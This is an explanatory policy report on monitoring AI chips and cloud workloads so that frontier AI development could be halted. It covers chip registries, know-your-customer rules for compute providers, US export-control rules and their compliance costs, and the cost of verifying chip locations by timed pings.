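# What standing monitoring of AI chips and cloud workloads costs firms and reveals about their customers

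## What is standing compute monitoring, and how is it tied to a halt?

Standing compute monitoring means continuously collecting information about AI chips, the people and firms that use them, and the jobs the chips run, while no halt is in force. "Compute" means computing power, which analysts measure either by the chips available or by the operations those chips perform. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centers. A halt is a coordinated, enforced stop to training the most capable ("frontier") AI models and to any other AI activity that the authorities judge dangerous.

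Parts of this monitoring already exist in export controls and cloud companies' billing records. The complete form exists only in proposals, many of them from researchers who want governments to be able to stop frontier AI development at short notice. A halt would depend on monitoring because a government has to find chips before it can switch them off.

### The chips and the firms that handle them

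In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the general case for governing AI through its hardware. Building a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Once somebody publishes a dataset or an algorithm, others can copy it at almost no cost, but a chip has a finite capacity and its holder can exclude other users. Large numbers of chips are also easy to notice. They give the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling.

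That cluster is now small compared with SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site in the public database of the research group Epoch AI, which draws 1,246 megawatts and has the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s. Such sites need huge chillers, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* describes as hard to hide, and analysts can estimate a site's capacity from satellite images and building permits. The method also works across borders. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia has roughly 7% of Colossus 2's compute.

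Smaller facilities are harder to detect, however. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Public catalogues of big sites also leave out most of the world's AI chips. The 60-odd very large data centers counted from Epoch AI's data in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), some still under construction, account for about 27% of deployed AI compute. Sales records cover more chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, Koopmanschap and Barten note, although knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better than outside researchers, but the gap explains why most proposals rely on records and reports from the firms that handle the chips.

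Those firms form a chain. A designer, most often Nvidia, creates the chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced ones. Server makers mount the chips in machines. A data-center operator supplies the building, power and cooling. A compute provider rents out the computing power to the customer, who runs the jobs. Smaller providers that mainly rent out AI chips are called "neoclouds". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Nvidia designed the chips, Crusoe built the buildings, Oracle owns the hardware, and OpenAI runs the jobs.

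Ownership of AI chips is far more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceX, which trains its own models, also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. A government that knew who owned every chip would therefore still need the providers' customer records to find out who was training what.

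### The case for an off switch

The fullest argument for preparing a halt in advance comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The team thinks that AI development on its present course will probably end in human extinction. It wants a halt that could last decades, but accepts that the political will for one is missing. So Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask only that humanity "preserve the option to halt". This option, which they call an off switch, consists of the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They don't settle who that authority should be, but mention the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as candidates. Halt readiness is having those means in place.

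Being able to halt and halting are separate things. Building an off switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development", MIRI's Malo Bourgon told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons, in testimony on openparliament.ca. A government could hold the capability for years and never use it, or use it in part. Barnett and Scher imagine several levels, which differ in how long the stop lasts and which activities it covers, and they suggest that a minimal version might operate inside the United States alone. (Software companies sell "kill switches" as well, but these are something else. The one that Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator cut off AI agents' credentials and has no reach over anybody's chips.)

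MIRI's first reason for building the infrastructure before deciding to use it is lead time. According to its *Summary* of the research agenda, construction could take years, and a disaster might come without a smaller one first as a warning. The second reason is that the job grows with delay. World AI computing capacity has risen about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Better algorithms also reduce the operations needed to train a model of a given ability, by about threefold each year according to the estimate adopted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The smallest cluster worth monitoring therefore shrinks at the same rate, and more owners have to be monitored.

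There is also a technical reason, which is that some of the hardware a halt might need could not be developed in the week of a crisis. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded how ready each possible measure was. Tracking shipments through manufacturers and inspecting data centers got the top grade, meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way. Location tracking through the chip's own hardware got the lowest grade, meaning that not even a working prototype existed. So did hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or attached to a chip that report on its use or enforce a rule.

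Barnett and Scher consider it "uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop AI development if it decides to. This is easier to accept for the legal and institutional parts of an off switch than for the technical part. A statute or a chain of command can sit unused for a decade, but at the growth rate just given, a list of chips that nobody had updated for a year would miss more than two thirds of the world's computing capacity. Private firms do most of the work of keeping such a list current. How much of the monitoring must run in ordinary times is less settled than the word "option" implies. Barnett and Scher list among their open questions which components need long preparation and which could follow at limited notice.

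They also concede that governments could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, but argue that careful design and multilateral control would reduce the danger. Some supporters of monitoring do not argue for a halt. Sastry and colleagues want it mainly so that regulators can see who is developing advanced AI. The 19 authors disagree about which measures are desirable, if any, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing.

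### Five components

A chip registry is a record of who holds which chips. In the version Sastry and colleagues sketch, chip producers, sellers and resellers would have to report each transfer to the authority that keeps the registry. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, but how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip is an open question.

Compute providers identify customers through know-your-customer checks, which banks must also run. The provider establishes who a customer is, who owns it and, under some rules, what it intends to do. It keeps the records and reports some of them, typically those on foreign or very large users, to a national regulator. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, called for such checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

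Location verification tests whether a chip is where it is supposed to be. An inspector can visit the site, or a server at a known location can time the chip's reply to a signal. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The chip's maker or owner would normally run the test, and the export-control authority would receive the result.

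Workload checks examine what the chips are doing. The compute provider is well placed to collect the data because it already meters chip-hours for billing and can see telemetry, the operating data that chips and servers report, such as power draw and utilization. It can use this data to try to classify workloads, inferring whether a job is AI training, inference (running a finished model) or something else, such as a weather simulation. Sastry and colleagues note that a cluster serving users needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads locally stored data. A regulator might receive the telemetry itself, only the provider's conclusion, or an attestation, which is a cryptographically signed statement by the chip about its identity, software or work.

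In an on-site inspection, inspectors enter the data center to count chips, examine the installation and take their own measurements. They work for a verification authority, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes as a technical body with staff from some of the signatory countries. Under such a treaty, the findings would leave the firm and could reach officials from a rival state, whereas a purely domestic regime would keep them with the national regulator.

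The five components do not have equal support. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that seven included a chip location registry and seven included on-site inspectors, but only two included know-your-customer checks for compute providers. This is probably because treaty drafters worry about what other states' chips are doing, while checking the identity of cloud customers is a matter for domestic regulators. None of the five finds deliberately hidden chips. Finding those depends on satellites, intelligence services and whistleblowers, so it falls mainly to governments. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this detection to be the first part of any regime to fail as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips.

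### Three packages

Proposals combine these components in many ways. Three packages cover most of the range.

| Package | Contents | What the authorities could establish |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Chip registry, customer identification, location verification | Who holds the chips, where they are, and who rents them |
| Middle | The light package plus workload checks | Also what kind of job is running, and on what scale, largely on the provider's word |
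| Heavy | The middle package plus resident inspectors or special hardware | Also whether the provider's account is true |

Special hardware can partly replace inspectors. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that checking how current chips are used requires physical access, such as inspectors taking measurements inside the building, whereas chips designed for verification might allow the same checks from a distance. Some special hardware could also stop chips, as well as report on their use. According to Axios, a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would have chips run only with a valid operating license, so withholding the license would stop the chip.

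The heavy package is modeled on the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty gives inspectors ongoing physical access to chips, at least at first, and forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size is about 600 times smaller than the smallest that satellites can reliably find, so enforcing the rule would depend almost entirely on records and inspection. The treaty describes a halt already in force, whereas the heavy package would put the same inspectors in the same buildings while training continued as usual. Scher and colleagues propose getting there in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

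Each package would also support a different kind of halt. With the light package, a government would know where the large clusters are and could order them all to power down, but this would also stop chatbots, coding tools and any scientific work on the same machines. To stop training while existing models keep running, the government would need to know what workloads the clusters are running. Persuading a rival power that training has stopped would also require evidence from a source other than the firm or its government. Koopmanschap and Barten expect reliable checks on use to increase political will for an agreement, because permitted work could continue. These checks are also the most intrusive for providers and their customers. The claim at issue is that the continuing compliance costs and loss of privacy from such monitoring are the main political obstacle to halt readiness, more than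 the decision to halt itself.

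## What does it cost cloud providers to identify and report their customers?

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government extend banks' know-your-customer duty to compute providers. Providers would identify customers who rent enough compute to develop a frontier model, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than controlling chip exports, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend access at any time, while an exporter can do neither once the chip has shipped. They also wanted officials to adjust the threshold over time so that it would cover frontier developers and exempt most other customers.

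*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers already hold most of the data needed to identify and report customers, including how much compute each customer has used, and could keep records for regulators without access to customers' confidential information. If so, identifying customers should be cheap. The US government's estimates also suggest a low cost, but they leave out several costs that matter to providers.

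### From sign-up to report

The most detailed official design for identifying and reporting cloud customers is a rule proposed in January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls. Its proposal covered every American company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software, a business known as "infrastructure as a service". This is much broader than renting out AI chips, and it included free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks.

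The provider first collects the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account. It needs these details from everyone to tell foreign customers from American ones, but it has to verify only the foreign ones. Each provider could choose its own method, with or without documents, as long as it led to a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. The Bureau left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

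If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, which the proposal defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25% of it. The provider would run the same checks on each of them as on the person opening the account. This would be easy for a start-up with three founders but take much longer for a customer owned through a chain of holding companies in several countries. The provider would have to repeat the process whenever the customer gained a new beneficial owner.

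The minimum list of data did not include what the customer wanted the compute for. Purpose mattered only under a separate provision on AI, which required a provider to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. This duty applied when the provider had "knowledge" of the training, which the Bureau defined to include awareness that the training was highly probable. The Bureau would also infer knowledge if a provider willfully avoided the facts.

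To tell whether a training run is large, a provider has to convert the chip-hours it bills for into arithmetic operations, the usual unit for training thresholds. The Bureau left its technical conditions for later, but the October 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 operations as its general threshold for reporting a model. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so reaching 10^26 would take at least 28 million chip-hours. Real training runs fall well short of that peak speed, and at 40% utilization the figure rises to about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,000 H100s running for three months. A customer that uses well under 28 million chip-hours at 16-bit precision is therefore below the threshold. At 8-bit precision the chip runs twice as fast, so the limit falls to 14 million. The calculation also works only if the provider sees all of the customer's computing,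 and a customer could divide a run among several providers.

Once a customer crosses the threshold, the provider would report the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run, but would not have to describe the model.

The provider then keeps its records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. The records must show what evidence the customer offered, how the provider tested it and how it resolved any discrepancy. If the provider cannot verify a customer, it can refuse the account or monitor it more closely while trying again. It must have a procedure for closing the account if verification fails, and a way to offer redress to legitimate customers who fail the check.

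Resellers complicate identification and reporting because the company that owns the machines does not know a reseller's customers. Under the proposal, an American provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran equivalent checks. It would have to give the Bureau a reseller's written procedures within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller was not following those procedures.

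### The estimate of January 2024

The Bureau estimated the cost of these duties by multiplying hours of work by wages. It used hourly rates of $118 for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer, double the average wage for each, to allow for benefits and overheads. The figures for annual certification below combine the Bureau's hours and wages for both roles.

| Task | Cost per firm | Cost for all firms |
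|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule (once) | $1,806 | $22,575 to $3.0 million |
| Designing the identification program (once) | $9,440 | $188,800 to $17.3 million |
| Checking new customers (yearly) | $3,894 to $38,940 | $77,880 to $71.5 million |
| Updating the program (yearly) | $4,872 to $39,624 | $97,440 to $72.8 million |
| Certifying compliance (yearly) | $1,729 to $3,617 | $34,580 to $6.6 million |

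On these figures, a firm would spend between about $22,000 and $93,000 in the first year, and between $10,500 and $82,000 in each later year. The draft treaty's limit on private chip holdings is based on 2025 prices, when 16 H100s cost about $500,000. At those prices, the upper first-year figure would buy only about three H100s.

The recurring total for all firms ranges from about $210,000 to $151 million a year, mostly because it is uncertain who counts as a provider. The low estimate assumes that 20 of 25 core cloud companies would have new work to do. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the Bureau thought that most of them did not resell cloud services and would not be affected. If only the 25 core companies had to comply, and each paid the highest estimated cost, the recurring total would be about $2 million a year. This figure is more useful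 for a scheme concerned with AI chips, although it leaves out many neoclouds and includes checks on customers who have no interest in AI.

The cost of checking one customer is less certain than the table suggests. The Bureau allowed about 20 minutes, or $39, per new account and assumed each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 covered accounts a year. Twenty minutes may be enough to compare a name with a payment card, but is very little time to trace the owners of a foreign company. The upper limit of 1,000 accounts is also low for a cloud company that sells worldwide. A provider that opened 100,000 foreign accounts a year would need 33,000 hours, or more than 16 full-time employees, and would spend $3.9 million even at the Bureau's estimate of $39 per account.

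Several costs are missing from the estimates. The proposal applied to both existing and new customers, but the estimate for carrying out the checks counts only new accounts. It includes staff time but not the secure record-keeping system that the rule would have required. The Bureau also had no estimate of the number of foreign resellers, because providers treat that number as a business secret. Some firms, however, would have paid less than the table implies, because many already collected email addresses and payment details, and a provider with good defenses against abuse could apply for an exemption.

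Industry raised the question of cost before the Bureau published any figures. The Bureau consulted on an earlier outline in 2021 and received 21 comments. Most commenters expected substantial compliance costs. Some doubted that the checks would work, since capable hackers know how to get past identity verification. Others feared losing business, because foreign customers might move to foreign providers if the Commerce Department could restrict their accounts. The Bureau's cost figures for American firms do not include such losses.

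The trade associations CCIA (2024) and NetChoice (2024) responded to the full proposal that April, as did the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of keeping malicious foreign actors off American clouds but predicted that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, were more favorable. Their *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* called customer identification an important step but advised the Bureau to delay the monitoring of AI models until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. The two measures face different risks of evasion, because a developer planning a very large training run has a strong reason to look for a country with no reporting duty, whereas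 an ordinary business is unlikely to change its cloud provider over an identity check.

The proposal had not become a final rule when President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation removed the presidential instruction to require the AI training reports and the checks on foreign resellers. The basic duty to identify foreign customers came from a separate order, which Trump had signed on January 19, 2021.

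### Reporting large training runs and clusters

That September, the Bureau published a second proposal in the Federal Register (2024), this one for American AI developers and owners of computing clusters. It would cover any compute provider that owned a large cluster, whoever its customers were.

The proposal's two thresholds were a training run of more than 10^26 operations and a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, with connections between its machines faster than 300 gigabits a second. Such a cluster would contain roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision assumed. Anyone above either threshold, or planning to cross it within six months, would notify the Bureau by email every quarter. The Bureau would then send questions about the company's training plans, the physical and digital security of its models, who owned and held the model weights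 (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The company would have 30 days to answer these questions and seven days to answer any follow-ups. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would still have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

The Bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents and gave no dollar figure. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all with ample resources. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two months of one person's time. At the hourly rates in the January proposal, this comes to between $39,000 and $52,000 per company and at most $785,000 in total. The estimate seems low for work that involves security specialists and model testers as well as lawyers. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be insignificant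 to a firm that can build a cluster of 50,000 H100s.

Growth in computing would have raised the number of companies covered. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is now about 15 to 30 times above the cluster threshold. The Bureau expected more companies to cross the line and planned to revise the thresholds, which might have limited the increase. But AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as not finalized (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and Trump revoked the executive order that called for it. The Bureau had already collected the same kind of information once, through a compulsory survey of AI developers in January 2024. It based both the survey and the proposed rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry.

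### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The checks that cloud providers now have to carry out come from export control. For years a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could rent one in a third country. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export. A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closed much of that gap. It took effect on November 19, 2026. The announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipments.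 (An executive order has US agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

Under the rule, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that serves certain customers on a large scale. These customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese, whoever signs the contract. The Bureau decides on license applications case by case.

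"Large scale" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). TPP, the standard export-control measure of chip power, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. It measures how much hardware the customers can use, regardless of how long they use it. A provider therefore needs to count the chips of each type it has made available, which is simpler than estimating the operations in a training run.

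Counting becomes harder when a provider has more than one site. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers" combined. Sites are linked if their network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Many cloud companies run their sites this way so they can move work to wherever there is spare capacity. The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation would simplify the count, but the operator would lose some of the efficiency that led it to link the sites.

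The duty continues after delivery. If a data center begins serving such customers above the threshold a year after the chips arrive, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a license then, even if they took no part in the original sale. Data centers that already provided such a service before the rule came out must get a license within 90 days of the effective date, by February 17, 2027, if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". For a neocloud that competes by offering the newest chips, being unable to buy the next generation could be worse than a fine.

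The one exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show on a shopping site or social network. These need no license because the Bureau considers them less of a security threat. A provider that relies on the exception has to find out what the customer is using the chips for, and may need evidence beyond the customer's word.

The rule also requires data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. This is a wider search than finding the ultimate parent's headquarters. A company headquartered in London with a large Chinese minority shareholder could pass the headquarters test and still need investigation.

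Besides these checks, the rule adds a license requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license, but the exporter has to report the shipments. Morrison Foerster says the Bureau also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements that gave Chinese companies remote access. Providers that relied on the old position may therefore have to pay for legal advice about contracts they have already completed. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

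### What a mid-sized provider has to find out

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at its peak 16-bit speed, so it takes about 760 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers, to reach the threshold of 12,000,000. At the 2025 price used above, they would cost about $24 million. The number is the same for the newer H200, which has more memory but the same peak speed. A separate Bureau of Industry and Security rule of January 2026 names the H200 as a chip with a TPP below 21,000, which is consistent with the figure of 15,800. Nvidia's B200, from the following generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough to cross the threshold.

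These are small clusters by the standards of frontier AI. A customer who ran 760 H100s for a year at 40% utilization would complete about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold for reporting a training run in the September 2024 proposal. That proposal's cluster threshold was about 70 to 130 times higher than the new one. The remote-access rule thus affects many more providers, including neoclouds that would not have had to report under the 2024 proposal. Since the new rule's threshold is fixed in TPP, the number of chips needed to reach it will keep falling as chips improve.

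Suppose a neocloud runs two linked data centers in Scandinavia, and three of its customers turn out to have ultimate parent companies in China.

| Customer | Site | Chips rented | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-sharing company | Norway | 300 H100s | 4.74 million |
| Robotics company | Sweden | 150 B200s | 5.40 million |
| Drug-design company | Norway | 120 H200s | 1.90 million |
| Total | | 570 chips | 12.04 million |

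None of the three customers comes near the threshold alone, but together they exceed it if the provider cautiously adds up all such customers across its linked sites. If the video company uses its chips only to recommend videos, its share would presumably drop out of the count, leaving 7.3 million. If the two sites were not linked, neither would exceed the threshold. The provider also needs to check more than its largest customers, because if it had failed to trace the drug-design company to its Chinese parent, it would have counted only 10.14 million and concluded it was under the threshold.

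For each sizeable customer, the provider would need to establish:

- the legal identity of the company that signs the contract and, if it is a reseller, of the companies that will actually use the chips;
- where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and whether anyone in China, Macau or another listed country owns or controls part of it, directly or through intermediaries;
- how many chips of each type the customer can use at each site, and whether those sites are linked;
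- whether the customer runs a commercial recommender system, if the provider wants to rely on the exception;
- whether the service began before November 19, 2026, and so needs a license by the February deadline;
- whether the customer's ownership, use or number of chips has changed since the last check.

The third item is already in the provider's systems. The others depend largely on corporate registries and on what the customer chooses to disclose. Morrison Foerster advises providers to review their contracts as well as their checks. A sensible contract would require the customer to report any change of ownership.

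At the Bureau's 2024 wage rates, checking a large customer would cost roughly $7,860 if it took 40 hours of an operations manager's time and 20 hours of a lawyer's. That is about 200 times the Bureau's figure for an ordinary new account, but a provider with 20 such customers would spend only about $157,000. Renting 760 H100s to one customer for a year at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would bring in about $13.3 million, more than a thousand times the cost of the check. The provider could lose all of that revenue if it turned the customer away, or if the customer went to a foreign competitor during the wait for a license.

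## What does it cost to verify where the chips are?

Checking customers is of little use if the chips are no longer in the data center listed in the provider's records. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 450,000 H100s would cost about $14 billion. The true number of smuggled chips could be very different, because researchers have to extrapolate from the ten or more schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed.

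An exported chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. A chip registry records the sales that firms declare, so a firm can evade it with a false declaration. Location verification checks the declaration against the chip's actual location. Export-control officials want it for chips sold abroad, and a government preparing for a halt would also need it for chips at home.

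### Timing a signed reply

The leading proposals would locate a chip by timing a signal between it and trusted servers in known places, called landmarks. GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through data-center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. One research team built a GPS-faking device for about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

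A later, unsigned technical note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out the ping-based procedure in detail. In outline:

1. The chip opens an encrypted connection to a landmark and proves its identity with a certificate that the manufacturer stored in the hardware.
2. That landmark passes the chip's network address to other landmarks near the chip's claimed location.
3. Each landmark sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the landmark measures the round trip.
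4. The landmark repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result, since congestion can only slow a signal down.
5. Each landmark converts its shortest time into a maximum distance. The chip must be in the area where the resulting circles overlap.
6. The landmarks repeat the whole check over hours or days, and the operator flags the chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

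Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. That is 200 km per millisecond. The one-way time is half the round trip, so if R is the round trip in milliseconds, the maximum distance in kilometers is

D = 200 × R / 2 = 100 × R

A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark.

In an IAPS example that uses real network timings, a Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal from a Tokyo data center takes 4.665 ms to reach Osaka, so the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka and cannot plausibly be in China. (The limit is well above the actual distance of about 400 km because internet traffic rarely takes the direct route.) If the company had resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal would take 24.24 ms and the limit would rise to 4,848 km. The regulator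 could then no longer rule out China and would have a reason to investigate.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one is inconclusive. If the regulator treats a slow reply as a failed check, smugglers gain nothing by adding delay or routing traffic through a VPN, because they need to make the chip seem closer than it is.

One way is to lease a private fiber line, which avoids the detours and congestion of the public internet. Such a line can beat the tighter limits that landmarks calculate from ordinary internet delays, but not the formula above, which already assumes a direct fiber at full speed. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad, Russia, and Gdansk, Poland, which are about 100 km apart, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

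Under the formula, a radio or laser link could also make a chip seem closer than it is. The regulator could respond by using the speed of light in a vacuum, which nothing can exceed, but a 10 ms round trip would then allow a distance of 1,500 km. In the Tokyo example, the limit would grow to 1,400 km and include part of China. IAPS's experiments suggest that chips in permitted places would often fail this stricter test, perhaps more than half the time.

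The timing check also works only if the chip's signing key stays secret. Anyone who copied the key could have a cheap computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Nvidia's public documents place the key on the chip, and extracting it would take highly specialized tools, according to an engineer quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Most AI chips also can't run the procedure alone, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to handle the messages. The technical note warns that designers must prevent this processor from copying the AI chip's credentials or using them remotely.

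### The estimate of under $1 million

IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The figure is low partly because the chips need no new parts. Nvidia and AMD chips already have security modules that could probably sign the replies after a firmware update. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the update would not be much work for Nvidia.

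The rest of the cost is in the landmarks. IAPS thinks that several dozen would be enough, because its scheme tests only whether a chip is outside the restricted countries. A few landmarks could cover the whole of North America, while a major city in East Asia might need one of its own. IAPS very tentatively puts the cost of each landmark at $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to host and maintain. Good accuracy worldwide would take a larger network, though still fewer than 500 landmarks according to the research that AI Frontiers cites. At IAPS's prices, the two networks would cost:

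| Number of landmarks | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | $270,000 to $810,000 | $414,000 to $1.3 million |
| 500 | $3.8 million to $11.3 million | $5.8 million to $17.8 million |

$1 million would pay for a small network for three years, but at the higher prices it would run out in the fourth year. Even the largest cost in the table is less than the price of 600 H100s. Renting servers from cloud companies, as AI Frontiers suggests, could reduce the set-up cost.

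These sums cover machines, hosting and maintenance, but not the firmware engineers or the analysts who would have to investigate suspicious readings. Chip owners would also bear some costs, because they would have to reconfigure the data center's firewall, which normally blocks pings from outside.

### Pings against inspections

The most thorough comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They conclude that verifying chips' locations would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost".

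*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares five categories of method for verifying where chips are. Inspectors can visit the site, have the owner mail in the hardware, or look at it over a video link. The owner can track its chips with inventory software. The fifth category, geolocation, includes GPS, pings, and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to. The paper judges each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings meet all four criteria. None of the others is secure enough, and some are also too imprecise or too hard to verify. For example, an owner could stage a video walkthrough or fake the footage with AI.

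The CSET team compared the two remaining methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modeling what pings and inspections would cost in each and how many diverted chips each method could be expected to find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. That consistency matters because nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert. However, the comparison covers only detection. A ping gives investigators a lead that somebody then has to check in person, so CSET recommends using inspections to follow up.

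By a rough calculation, pings are cheaper than site visits. If two inspectors each spend 40 hours on a foreign site, at the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 rate of $118 an hour for an operations manager, and their combined travel costs $6,000, one visit costs about $15,400. Visiting 1,000 sites would then cost $15.4 million a year. If pings cleared 95% of the sites, visiting the other 50 would cost about $772,000. That is still more than three times the yearly cost of running 36 landmarks, which is at most $234,000.

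Follow-up work is therefore one reason CSET's verdict is more cautious than IAPS's. The two schemes also differ in scope. IAPS priced a network that could show that chips were outside the restricted countries. CSET has in mind a permanent enforcement system, in which a single body would track every chip's intended location through each resale and report any chip found elsewhere. A third party certified by the Bureau would run the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports. This would require a registry and staff to maintain it, and the Bureau would have to supervise the operator. CSET also recommends a trial period in which companies choose their own methods, so several firms might pay to develop systems before the Bureau settled on one.

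The Bureau could not easily do this work itself. Avellar says its budget is relatively small and its technology is outdated, and doubts that the $450 million the Trump administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. Annual visits to 1,000 sites would take about 3% of that sum. Avellar would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports and use pings as the first check, followed by a video or site inspection if something looks wrong. Exporters could do much of this, and so could independent auditors if the Bureau set up a system to accredit them.

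### Fleet Intelligence

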